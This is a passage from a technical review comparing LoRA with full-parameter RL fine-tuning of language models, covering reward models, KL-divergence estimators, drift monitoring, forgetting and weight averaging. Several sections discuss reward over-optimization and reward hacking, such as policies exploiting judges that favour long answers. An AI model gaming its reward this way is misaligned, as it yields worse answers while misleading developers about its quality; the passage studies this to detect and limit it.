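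On Reddit summaries, the smallest model won 48.4% of comparisons when fully trained and 31.7% when trained with LoRA. LoRA achieved slightly less than half of full training's gain. Sidahmed and colleagues describe LoRA as falling "marginally short" on the smallest model, which understates a gap of nearly 17 points. They take the results as a sign that LoRA works better on larger models. That may be right, but the evidence is mostly this one result. The LoRA score for message summaries is also 31.7%, so the table may contain a copying error.

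Some of the phone-control runs seem to have trained badly. On the XS model, LoRA beat full training by 17 points, which is hard to explain by LoRA training fewer weights. On the XXS model, both methods ended well below the pre-RL score. A poor learning rate could explain both results.

### A comparison with rubric rewards

Many comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use a checker for the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a reward closer to human preferences. A language model rated each answer using a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. No one trained this judge on human preferences for the task, so it isn't a classic reward model, but a policy can exploit it in much the same way.

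The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions for 100 steps of GRPO, with 64 responses per step and no KL penalty. They used full training for their main results and repeated three of the setups with rank-32 LoRA adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices. GPT-4o-mini then graded the policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with its own rubrics.

The LoRA comparison used 1,000 prompts and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. The last column below comes from all 3,931 English prompts, with answers cut off at 8,192 tokens.

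| Judge supplying the reward | Full, short limit | LoRA, short limit | Full, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 | 0.338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring answers they disagreed on | 0.330 | 0.295 | 0.347 |

With the short limit, LoRA tied with full training under one judge and scored lower in the other two setups. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA's three identical scores mean the adapter had run out of capacity. That seems unlikely, because the policy received 6,400 ratings, which would carry only 32,000 bits even at 5 bits each, and a rank-32 adapter for a model of this size has tens of millions of weights.

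The learning rate is a more likely cause. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Thinking Machines Lab recommends giving LoRA about 15 times the learning rate of full training for runs this short. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, LoRA's reward rose more slowly during training. Its answers also averaged 1,629 characters after RL, almost the same as the 1,610 before, as expected if the policy had barely begun to change.

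The tie under GPT-4o-mini isn't reliable either, because the short limit lowered full training's score. Full training lengthened the average answer to 3,869 characters, and 43% of the answers reached the limit. When the fully trained policy could write up to 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.339 instead of 0.296. LoRA's answers were short, so a longer limit could have raised its score much less, and full training would probably have scored higher than LoRA.

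Some of the extra length may have arisen because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers. Liu and colleagues recommend LoRA as one way to keep answers short. They also tried full training with a length penalty, which produced answers averaging 1,815 characters and scored 0.314 with the short limit, at least as good as LoRA's 0.295. A developer who wants shorter answers can therefore penalise length without using LoRA.

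### Models with a trillion weights

LoRA's savings matter most on very large models. According to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, the research group Mind Lab used LoRA in December 2025 for RL on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with 64 GPUs and got results close to those of full training. LMSYS (2026), an organisation that develops software for serving models, ran LoRA RL on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 76.7%. This is a large gain, but we can't tell from it how much better or worse full training would have done.

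Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026) compares the methods on models of different sizes, measuring each gain as a share of the room left for improvement. Full-parameter RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 8.3% on AIME 2025 and 25.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rank-8 LoRA on a 32-billion-parameter model gained 20.6% and 33.0%. Mind Lab acknowledges that the comparison changes model size and training method together, so it can't show which method is better for the same model. The results do suggest that a developer with a fixed budget may do better with LoRA on a large model than with full training on a small one.

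The AIME and GPQA questions have checkable answers, so these results also don't show how well a model with a trillion weights learns preferences when trained with LoRA.

### Whether a tie on mathematics carries over to preferences

The best evidence that LoRA can match full training comes from mathematics. In addition to the rank-1 results, *SRPO* reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difference of about half a problem out of 30.

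There is good reason to expect similar results with a preference model, because the reward only scales each response's gradient, and LoRA restricts that gradient in the same way whether a checker or a preference model produced the reward. Google's results with PaLM 2 S fit this expectation. LoRA came close to full training or outperformed it on five tasks with learned rewards, even with adapters only on the attention matrices.

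The KL penalty provides another reason. Sidahmed and colleagues maximise (1 − β) times the reward minus β times the KL divergence. At the best possible policy, moving probability from one response to another can't increase this total. That condition gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) · (1 − β)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on which weights the developer trains. If both methods have enough freedom and train for long enough, they should therefore reach the same policy, with the same reward and the same drift.

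The formula also shows why equal rewards don't guarantee equally good answers. The team set β to 0.05 for summaries, so (1 − β)/β is 19. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 0.2, the best policy under this formula makes that answer about 45 times as probable as it would with the correct reward. LoRA and full training could reach the same reward because both had learned to give the same overrated answers. This is a much smaller problem when the reward comes from a checker.

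Real runs stop before they reach the best policy, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. As training continues, the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem known as reward over-optimization. Suppose a policy's win rate with human raters starts at 50%, peaks at 70% when the KL divergence reaches 10, and falls to 60% at a KL divergence of 25. A LoRA run that stops at a KL divergence of 4 and a full training run that stops at 25 might then both have a win rate of 60%, but further training would improve the LoRA policy and make the fully trained one worse.

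Over-optimization can also make the method with the lower reward the better one. If LoRA learns more slowly and both runs stop after the same number of steps, LoRA may get a lower reward but give better answers, because it hasn't yet passed the point where more training makes answers worse. That advantage would come from stopping early, so a developer could also get it by ending the full-parameter run sooner.

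The choice of judge can change how trained policies compare. When GPT-4o-mini graded Liu and colleagues' fully trained policies on HealthBench, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings scored 33.9 out of 100 and the one trained on DeepSeek's ratings scored 33.8. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, graded the same answers, the first policy scored 30.8 and the second 33.2. Part of the first policy's original score apparently came from matching what GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly. A comparison between LoRA and full training could be skewed in the same way if the judge that supplied the reward also graded the results.

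It is unclear whether LoRA makes a policy more or less likely to exploit its reward. Liu and colleagues found that LoRA kept answers shorter, which might mean less exploitation. Sidahmed and colleagues warn that methods like LoRA can be prone to overfitting and reward hacking, although they don't measure either. Low rank alone probably offers little protection, because many exploits are simple. Morris and colleagues got most of RL's gain on GSM8K by training only 120 weights, so a rank-16 adapter should be able to learn to write longer answers or refuse more requests. Neither Liu's nor Sidahmed's team reports how far its policies drifted, so their results don't show whether a LoRA policy is less prone to exploiting the reward or just hasn't trained for long enough to start.

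## Measuring drift, and whether LoRA can replace the KL penalty

If a LoRA run reaches less reward than full training, measuring drift is the only way to tell whether the adapter restrained the policy or the policy learned less. KL divergence measures drift as an average over every response the policy could write. There are too many responses to list, so software estimates the average from a sample, and the choice of estimator affects both the penalty and the measurement.

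### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Take a policy that can produce only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and RL has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The exact KL divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The usual estimator computes the log-ratio only for the token the policy sampled, which gives 0.470 for "yes" and −0.916 for "no". The average over many samples approaches the true KL divergence of 0.193, but neither value is close to it, and one is negative, which a KL divergence can never be.

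Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) calls this estimator k1 and describes two alternatives, k2 and k3. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, then k1 is −ln q, k2 is ½(ln q)², and k3 is q − 1 − ln q. The extra term in k3, q − 1, averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so adding it reduces the noise without changing the average. Some software instead clamps k1, replacing negative values with zero.

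| Estimator | "yes" | "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1, the log-ratio | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k1, clamped at zero | 0.470 | 0 | 0.376 | 0.19 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |
| Full sum over the vocabulary | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |

Clamping nearly doubles the estimate here, and the relative error is larger when drift is small. If the policy has only moved to 0.51 and 0.49, the true KL divergence is 0.0002, but the clamped estimate averages 0.0101, about fifty times the true value. Clamped figures from one project therefore can't be compared with unclamped figures from another.

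The advantage of k3 over k1 also shrinks as drift grows. In Schulman's test on two normal distributions with a true KL divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value and that of k3 was 1.4 times. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value.

The estimator in the last row of the table sums over all possible next tokens, using probabilities that both models compute anyway. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that this estimate has the right average, never goes below zero and is never noisier than k1. Some noise remains because the earlier tokens are still sampled. They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. The full sum gave 6.76 ± 0.11 and k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. They applied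 k3 to whole responses, where q can become very large if the policy writes a negative review to which the original model gave a high probability. Most RL software applies k3 token by token, which should make such extremes rarer.

Storing the full set of probabilities takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one model's probabilities take 300 kilobytes per position at 16 bits each. For monitoring, the software can compute the sum at each position and then discard the probabilities.

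Two mistakes can spoil any of these estimates. One is scoring text that the policy didn't write. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 then doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. If the reference model had written the tokens in the example, half of them would be "yes" and k3 would average 0.339. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.193, and that of the reference from the policy is 0.223.

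The other mistake is mixing drift per token with drift per response. A drift of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over a 200-token response, so a policy that learns to write longer answers will drift further per response even if its drift per token stays the same.

### When a good estimator makes a bad penalty

PPO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, and GRPO adds it to the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same KL estimator can work in one place and fail in the other.

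When the penalty is part of the reward, each token gets its own penalty, and training moves probability toward the token with the smaller one. In the example, k1 gives "yes" a penalty of 0.470 and "no" a bonus of 0.916, so it pushes the policy back toward even odds. But k3 gives "yes" a penalty of 0.095 and "no" a penalty of 0.584, which pushes the policy further from the reference. It gives the larger penalty to whichever token's probability has changed by the larger ratio, even if that token became less likely. The clamped estimator pushes in the same direction as k1, but only a third as hard.

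The gradient of k1 in the loss averages to zero, so it adds only noise. Raising the probability of "yes" by a small amount δ raises its log-ratio by δ/0.8, and "yes" makes up 0.8 of the samples, so it contributes δ to the average. The probability of "no" falls by δ, which contributes −δ and cancels the change from "yes".

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with checkable answers:

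| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, correct gradient | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried | Stable, but with a different gradient from the intended one |

GRPO uses k3 in the loss. This trains stably because it amounts to penalizing the opposite KL divergence, that of the reference from the policy, at each token. It still did worse than using k1 in the reward. With β at 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For the Llama model, the relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

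These results make it harder to test whether LoRA can do without a KL penalty. If LoRA performs equally well with and without one, the reason may be that the penalty was poor.

### Why few trained weights can still mean large drift

LoRA trains a small share of the weights, but a small change can have a large effect if all its parts move the output in the same direction. Suppose the vector that enters a model's output layer has 4,096 entries, each about +1 or −1. If training changes each of the 4,096 weights that produce one token's score by 0.001, with the same sign as the matching entry, the score rises by about 4.1. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the token's odds rise 60-fold, and a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.38. The KL divergence at that position is about 1.1.

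This change has rank one. If the same 4,096 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the token's odds would typically move by about 7%. Both versions alter the same number of weights and have the same overall size, but differ in direction. Gradient descent favours directions in which the changes add up, because those affect the reward most.

LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen, but the same arithmetic applies to the matrices it adapts. Later layers can amplify a change made in an early one.

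### LoRA without a penalty on AlpacaFarm

The idea that LoRA might replace the KL penalty in RLHF comes mainly from Sun and colleagues, who trained LLaMA 7B with PPO using AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF experiments. They took AlpacaFarm's released supervised model and its reward model, which was learned from human preferences, and redid only the RL stage, on 20,000 instructions. Full training with AlpacaFarm's software needs eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, while their LoRA version ran on two.

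The adapters had rank 8 and a scaling constant α of 64, and they covered only the attention matrices. Lowering α to 1, the default in the LoRA code used, reduced the win rate by about 6 points, probably because it slowed learning as a much lower learning rate would.

A pool of language models, including GPT-4, compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The LoRA figures are averages of three runs after 100 steps, with β at 0.02 where there was a penalty:

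| Training | Penalty in the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | – | 37.0% |
| Full PPO, AlpacaFarm's released model | Clamped k1 | 46.7% |
| LoRA | Clamped k1 | 47.5% |
| LoRA | k1 | 46.7% |
| LoRA | k2 | 47.1% |
| LoRA | k3 | 49.0% |
| LoRA | Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% |
| LoRA | None | 48.2% |
| LoRA | None, with dropout raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 48.4% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the policy and the reference model each with the average of the two, instead of with each other. It gave the best win rate at every point after step 60.

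Removing the penalty clearly did not lower the win rate, but the ranking of the penalties is less certain. Sun and colleagues report standard errors of 0.3 points or less, which cover only the variation between runs. With 805 instructions, a single win rate also has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, although using the same instructions for every policy cancels part of it. Win rates also depend on the judges. After an update, AlpacaFarm's own leaderboard listed the released full-parameter model at 49.25%, compared with the 46.7% that Sun and colleagues measured for the same model.

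The comparison with full training has other weaknesses. The released model had trained for the equivalent of 40 of Sun and colleagues' steps, while the LoRA policies had trained for 100. The released model's developers had also chosen it from several checkpoints by win rate. Most importantly, Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full training without the KL penalty. Full training might also have kept its win rate without the penalty, in which case LoRA would not be the reason the win rate held.

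### How far the AlpacaFarm policies drifted

Sun and colleagues also measured drift on 28,000 tokens by summing over the full vocabulary. Drift rose steadily under every penalty. By step 180, the policy trained without a penalty had drifted about six times as far as the policy trained with k1.

This counts against the strong version of their hypothesis. If LoRA had held the policy's outputs in place, removing the penalty would have made little difference to drift. Both runs used LoRA, yet their drift differed sixfold. The win rate did hold up without the penalty, staying between 47% and 49%.

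Win rates were best at a KL divergence of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 per token, and fell significantly beyond that. The reward model's score kept rising past that range, in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Earlier projects with full-parameter training had found the same relation.

The square root appears because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the probabilities. In the two-token example, moving "yes" from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a KL divergence of 0.0002, and moving it to 0.52 gives 0.0008. Reward rises roughly in proportion to the change, so doubling the gain in reward roughly quadruples the KL divergence.

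To find where this relation ends, the team rewarded a policy for drifting. The relation stopped being linear when the square root passed 0.4, a KL divergence of 0.16 per token, after which reward levelled off or fell. Sun and colleagues suggest watching for this change as a sign of over-optimization. But win rates had already begun to fall at about 0.12, so in their own runs the warning would have come late.

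They also measured the policies' factual precision by having each one write biographies of 183 people. An automated system split each biography into single claims and calculated the share that were correct.

| Policy | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full PPO, released model | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
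| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

LoRA lost almost no precision, while the released full model lost five points. Longer answers tend to include more obscure claims, so the length of the full model's answers probably explains some of its loss. Length may not explain all of the loss, because the LoRA policy without a penalty wrote nearly as much and scored almost four points higher. The adapter didn't prevent RL from changing that policy's behaviour, since its answers were 80% longer than before PPO. The table includes only one fully trained model, from a different training run with different settings, so it can't show that LoRA itself preserved factual precision.

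### GRPO without a penalty

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper, ran the comparison that Sun and colleagues couldn't. They used GRPO on GSM8K, so the reward came from a program instead of a preference model. With Gemma-3-1B, they trained rank-16 LoRA and full training, each with and without a KL penalty, for 300 steps:

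| Training | KL penalty | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 3.0 |
| Full | No | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Yes | Just under 4.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | No | Just under 4.0 |

Both LoRA policies drifted about a tenth as far as their full-parameter counterparts. This is the best direct evidence that LoRA can act as a regularizer, since LoRA reached higher reward with less drift and didn't collapse when the KL penalty was removed.

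The learning rate weakens this evidence considerably. Rottman and colleagues report one rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for all their runs. Compared with the rates that Hugging Face and Tian and colleagues used, this is five times as high for full training and half as high for LoRA. The high rate alone may have caused full training to collapse. It is also odd that the KL penalty reduced full training's drift only modestly, yet the reward was 3 with the penalty and 0 without it. Each run used a single random seed, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

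The team also trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at ranks from 4 to 128. Drift grew with rank in all three, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Averaged over the ranks, dropping the KL penalty changed accuracy by between −0.04 and +1.5 points on GSM8K, and by less than 0.2 points on MATH-500. The paper lists no scores from before RL, so it's unclear how much the models had learned at these levels of drift.

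Rottman and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the link between rank and drift. For a network with one layer, they prove that the KL divergence is at most μe^μ, where

μ = √(rk) · ( ‖B₀‖ · ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ · ‖ΔB‖ )

Here r is the rank, k is the width of the input, the zeros mark starting values, and ‖ ‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The proof would work without the factor √r, because a matrix can never lengthen a vector by more than its maximum stretch, whatever its rank. That undercuts their explanation that low ranks limit drift because of √r. An upper bound on drift also can't show that drift approaches it. They call the result a heuristic and warn that a deep network could amplify small low-rank changes. The measured trend is better evidence than the bound, though it too may depend on how they scaled the adapters, since they don't give α.

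### Full training without a penalty, and LoRA that collapses

Full-parameter training with checkable rewards often doesn't need a KL penalty either, which makes LoRA's success without one less striking. DAPO, the variant of GRPO used in many recent projects, has no KL penalty. Shah and colleagues got higher accuracy with lower values of β. Liu and colleagues' full-parameter medical policies also improved without a penalty, even with a language model as the judge.

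Some teams have kept the KL penalty for long runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes the argument that models naturally move away from the reference when they learn long chains of reasoning, but reports that a penalty made training more stable and kept answers varied. When the penalty began to dominate the loss, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and continued training. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty also helped in asynchronous training, where the responses come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. Runs without a penalty became unstable, and a β of only 0.005 stabilized them.

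A strong penalty can also prevent learning. *ARMOR* (2026) studied policies at the point where over-optimization begins, and found that a β of 1.0 kept them stable only by blocking any improvement. The paper also notes that the usual KL penalty penalizes a policy for writing what the reference model wouldn't, but hardly penalizes it for dropping what the reference model would write. For example, if the reference uses two good styles equally often and the policy keeps only one, the KL divergence is just ln 2, or 0.69, for the whole response, while the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite.

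LoRA also clearly fails to keep training stable in some cases. *Structure Over Scale* trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics with no KL penalty. LoRA policies scored between 76% and 79% at ranks from 1 to 32, 73.1% at rank 64, and 4.7% at rank 128. These runs kept α at 32 and divided it by the rank, so the growing multiplier suggested earlier can't have caused the collapse. A learning rate that suited only the lower ranks could still have caused it. Most of the change in the collapsed adapters was in a few directions, so the collapse didn't require a change spread across all 128.

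Drift depends on an adapter's starting values as well as its rank. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) trained adapters with DAPO and found that PiSSA and MiLoRA, which differ from LoRA in their starting values, had a higher KL divergence than ordinary LoRA and collapsed.

### What LoRA can be credited with

The evidence suggests that in short runs at commonly used learning rates, a low-rank adapter often drifts less than full training and can keep its reward or win rate without a KL penalty. Nobody has shown that the adapter would still drift less in RLHF with a preference model if both methods had well-tuned learning rates and reached the same reward.

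LoRA also can't replace the penalty. The penalty gives training a stopping point, because beyond a certain drift each further gain in reward is smaller than the added penalty. Without it, the policy can keep gaining reward from any response that the reward model overrates, and an adapter only restricts the weight changes that can produce such responses. The steady rise in drift on AlpacaFarm is consistent with this.

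Dropping the penalty saves little. A LoRA policy can serve as its own reference model with the adapter switched off, so the only saving is one forward pass per response. Rottman and colleagues report that this cuts training time by 7–20%, but those figures match the differences in minutes, and their run times imply a saving of about 5–11%. Leaving the penalty out is reasonable for a short run with a reliable checker, but with a learned preference model, the saving doesn't justify removing the only term in the objective that limits total drift.

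### A monitoring routine

A developer should measure drift whether or not the run uses a KL penalty. About 150 held-out prompts are enough to start with, since 150 answers of 200 tokens give slightly more text than Sun and colleagues used. A second set of prompts from outside the training data can reveal drift that the first set misses.

Before training, the KL divergence should be zero apart from rounding. If it isn't, the reference model may be the wrong checkpoint, or the two models may be receiving differently formatted prompts. Every 10 or 20 steps during training, the current policy answers all the prompts at temperature 1, which leaves its sampling probabilities unchanged. The software computes the full-vocabulary KL divergence on those answers and logs it per token and per response, along with reward and answer length. At a few checkpoints, a judge not involved in producing the reward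 should compare the answers with the starting model's.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| KL near zero, reward flat | The policy is barely learning | Raise the learning rate |
| Sudden jump in KL | A bug, or too high a learning rate | Stop and check samples, then restart from the last good checkpoint at a lower rate |
| Reward no longer rises with the square root of KL | Over-optimization | Compare earlier checkpoints with the separate judge |
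| Reward rises, judge's win rate falls | Reward hacking | Return to the best checkpoint and raise β |
| KL per response rises, KL per token doesn't | Longer answers | Check whether the reward favours length |
| Answers to one prompt become alike | The policy is dropping valid answers | Score some of the reference model's own answers under both models |

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* also says that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. Smaller values have no universal limit. The range of 0.05 to 0.12 per token applies to one model and one reward model, and for any other pairing a developer has to find the range by plotting the judge's win rate against drift. Low drift on these prompts also doesn't show that the model has kept its older abilities, which need separate tests.

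If the developer resets the reference model during a long run, they should still measure drift from the original one, because otherwise measured drift returns to zero at each reset. To test whether LoRA makes the KL penalty unnecessary for a particular task, the developer can run the same adapter with β at zero and at a small value such as 0.02, then compare the judge's win rates at equal drift.

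## Testing what the model forgets

The abilities a model had before training need separate tests. Comparing LoRA with full-parameter training on these tests requires care, because a method usually forgets less when it has learned less.

### Setting up the test

To test for forgetting, the developer chooses abilities that the starting model has and that the RL prompts don't exercise. For a policy trained on chat requests, those might be reading comprehension, translation, general knowledge and code. The developer scores the starting model and saved checkpoints on each ability, using the same prompts and sampling settings, then plots each checkpoint's reward against its score on these abilities. If the reward comes from a preference model, a separate judge's win rate is safer to plot than the reward.

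Small losses are hard to detect. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point drop on a single benchmark is weak evidence of forgetting.

Some apparent forgetting is only a change of format. A policy trained to be friendly may put the right answer inside a sentence that an exact-match grader rejects. *CapTrack* (2026), which measures forgetting across many abilities, found that GRPO's larger declines were in instruction following and keeping to a format. Reading a few dozen answers that were marked correct before RL and wrong after it will show whether a benchmark has detected a lost ability or a change of format.

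Here is a made-up example of how a comparison can mislead. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Steps | Full: reward | Full: translation | LoRA: reward | LoRA: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 35 | 0.5 | 35.7 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 33 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 30 | 1.5 | 33 |

LoRA and full training score the same at equal reward, with both at 35 when the reward is 1.0 and 33 when it is 1.5. After 300 steps LoRA has lost 3 points and full training 6, because LoRA's reward rises more slowly. The developer could have matched 300 steps of LoRA by stopping full training at step 200. If LoRA had scored 34.5 at a reward of 1.5, it would have forgotten less than full training for the same reward.

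One run per method gives only one curve, and a different learning rate might give a better one. It is fairer to train each method at several rates and compare the two Pareto frontiers, which are the upper edges of the methods' clouds of points. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint of that method scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. Each method needs about the same number of checkpoints, because extra noisy points extend the frontier by chance.

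### What supervised training showed first

The belief that LoRA protects old abilities comes mostly from supervised training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) trained models on code and mathematics, then tested them on older abilities. After instruction training on code, the fully trained model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full training and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256. LoRA at ordinary ranks also learned substantially less than full training. For the same amount of learning, the two methods mostly forgot similar amounts, although in some code runs LoRA learned as much as full training and forgot less.

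Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the comparison with a range of learning rates for each method. They trained GPT-2 on mathematics, instructions and code, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics. For any LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully trained one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full training used the same optimizer as pretraining. Llama-2-7B gave the same ranking. When they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned best, they reproduced Biderman's result, but full training also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate.

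Other supervised results are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full training even when both fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at large learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught facts to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the two methods forgot about the same amount when they learned the same amount. On medical questions, for instance, LoRA learned 193 answers and lost 286, while full training learned 191 and lost 264.

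A model can score low on forgetting because it never learned the tasks well, so a low score doesn't guarantee better performance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full training and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully trained model ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

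### The alignment tax under a preference reward

The most complete test of forgetting in preference training is by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They began with OpenLLaMA-3B, trained it on shared ChatGPT conversations, and then aligned it using human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored it before and after alignment on three groups of abilities:

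- common sense, by accuracy on the ARC, RACE and PIQA question sets
- reading comprehension, by F1 (word overlap with the right answer) on SQuAD and DROP
- French-to-English translation, by BLEU

Most of the experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each round, the current policy generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model selects the best answer to each, and the policy trains on those answers as supervised examples. The main run had ten rounds. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Performance on common sense improved at first and then fell, so testing only an early checkpoint would have shown no loss in common sense.

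The team then tried to reduce the loss in several ways:

| Method | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps an earlier policy | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 or L2 penalty | Charges for changes to the weights | Five strengths of each |
| LoRA, feed-forward matrices only | Limits the rank of the change | Ranks 16 to 512; only 512 reached a reasonable reward |
| LoRA, feed-forward and attention | The same, in more matrices | Rank 16 reached a good reward |
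| Distillation | Charges for differences from the starting model's outputs | Three strengths |
| Model averaging | Mixes the weights from before and after training | The full range of mixtures |

All of these methods, including LoRA, reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. Model averaging had the best trade-off between the two, with a frontier above nearly all the others.

The LoRA result is weaker evidence about RL than it looks. To test most of these methods, Lin and colleagues first ran ordinary full-parameter training until the reward levelled off, saving the best answers along the way. They then trained the starting model on those answers with LoRA or a penalty in place. The LoRA policy therefore imitated another policy's answers, whereas in RL it would have learned from its own. Lin and colleagues also list the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full training, which probably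 put one of the two at a disadvantage.

Under PPO, the team compared model averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. With a penalty below 0.05, full-parameter PPO collapsed before it reached its highest reward. The team remarks that LoRA may reach a higher reward because it can train for longer without collapsing. The paper does not plot how much LoRA and full-parameter training forget under PPO.

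### Averaging instead of restricting

Model averaging restricts nothing during training. Once RL has finished, the developer computes

W_avg = (1 − s) · W_before + s · W_after

for every large matrix, where s is the share of the trained model. At s = 1 the policy is unchanged, and at s = 0 it is the starting model again. Each value of s takes only a little arithmetic and another round of evaluation, so a single training run gives a whole trade-off curve.

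An approximation in Liu, Wang and Zhang's paper suggests why moving the weights part of the way back can help. At the end of pretraining, small changes to the weights have almost no first-order effect on the pretraining loss, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the change, while the gain in reward starts out proportional to the change. Halving a small change would keep half the reward gain and remove three quarters of the forgetting. This should hold only roughly in RLHF, which starts from a supervised model and can move the weights further than the approximation allows. The approximation also can't explain why averaging does better than early stopping, which keeps the change small too. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the averaged model uses features from both models, but they prove this only for a simplified classifier.

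For LoRA, averaging is simpler still. Substituting W + (α/r) · BA for W_after gives

W_avg = W + s · (α/r) · BA

which is the same adapter turned down. A developer can train with LoRA for its memory savings and choose s afterwards, with no second copy of the weights.

Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they report reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, that would keep only a fifth of the change RLHF made, which seems very unlikely to preserve the reward gain. The advice makes more sense if 0.2 is the share of the pre-RLHF weights, which is s = 0.8 in the notation used here. It is safest to start at s = 1 and lower it until the separate judge's win rate begins to fall.

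They also averaged one third of the layers at a time. Averaging only the first eight of 26 layers raised the reward and improved the old abilities. They report the same pattern in models trained with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. If partly undoing the changes to the lowest layers helps, those changes may not have been needed. This fits the visual-mathematics result that freezing the early third did no visible harm, but nobody in this project trained with those layers frozen.

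A refined version of averaging chooses a separate ratio for each third of the model. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gain in win rate is close to the sampling error of about one point, so we can safely conclude only that averaging recovered some old ability without visibly lowering the win rate.

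### Drift on the new task as a warning of forgetting

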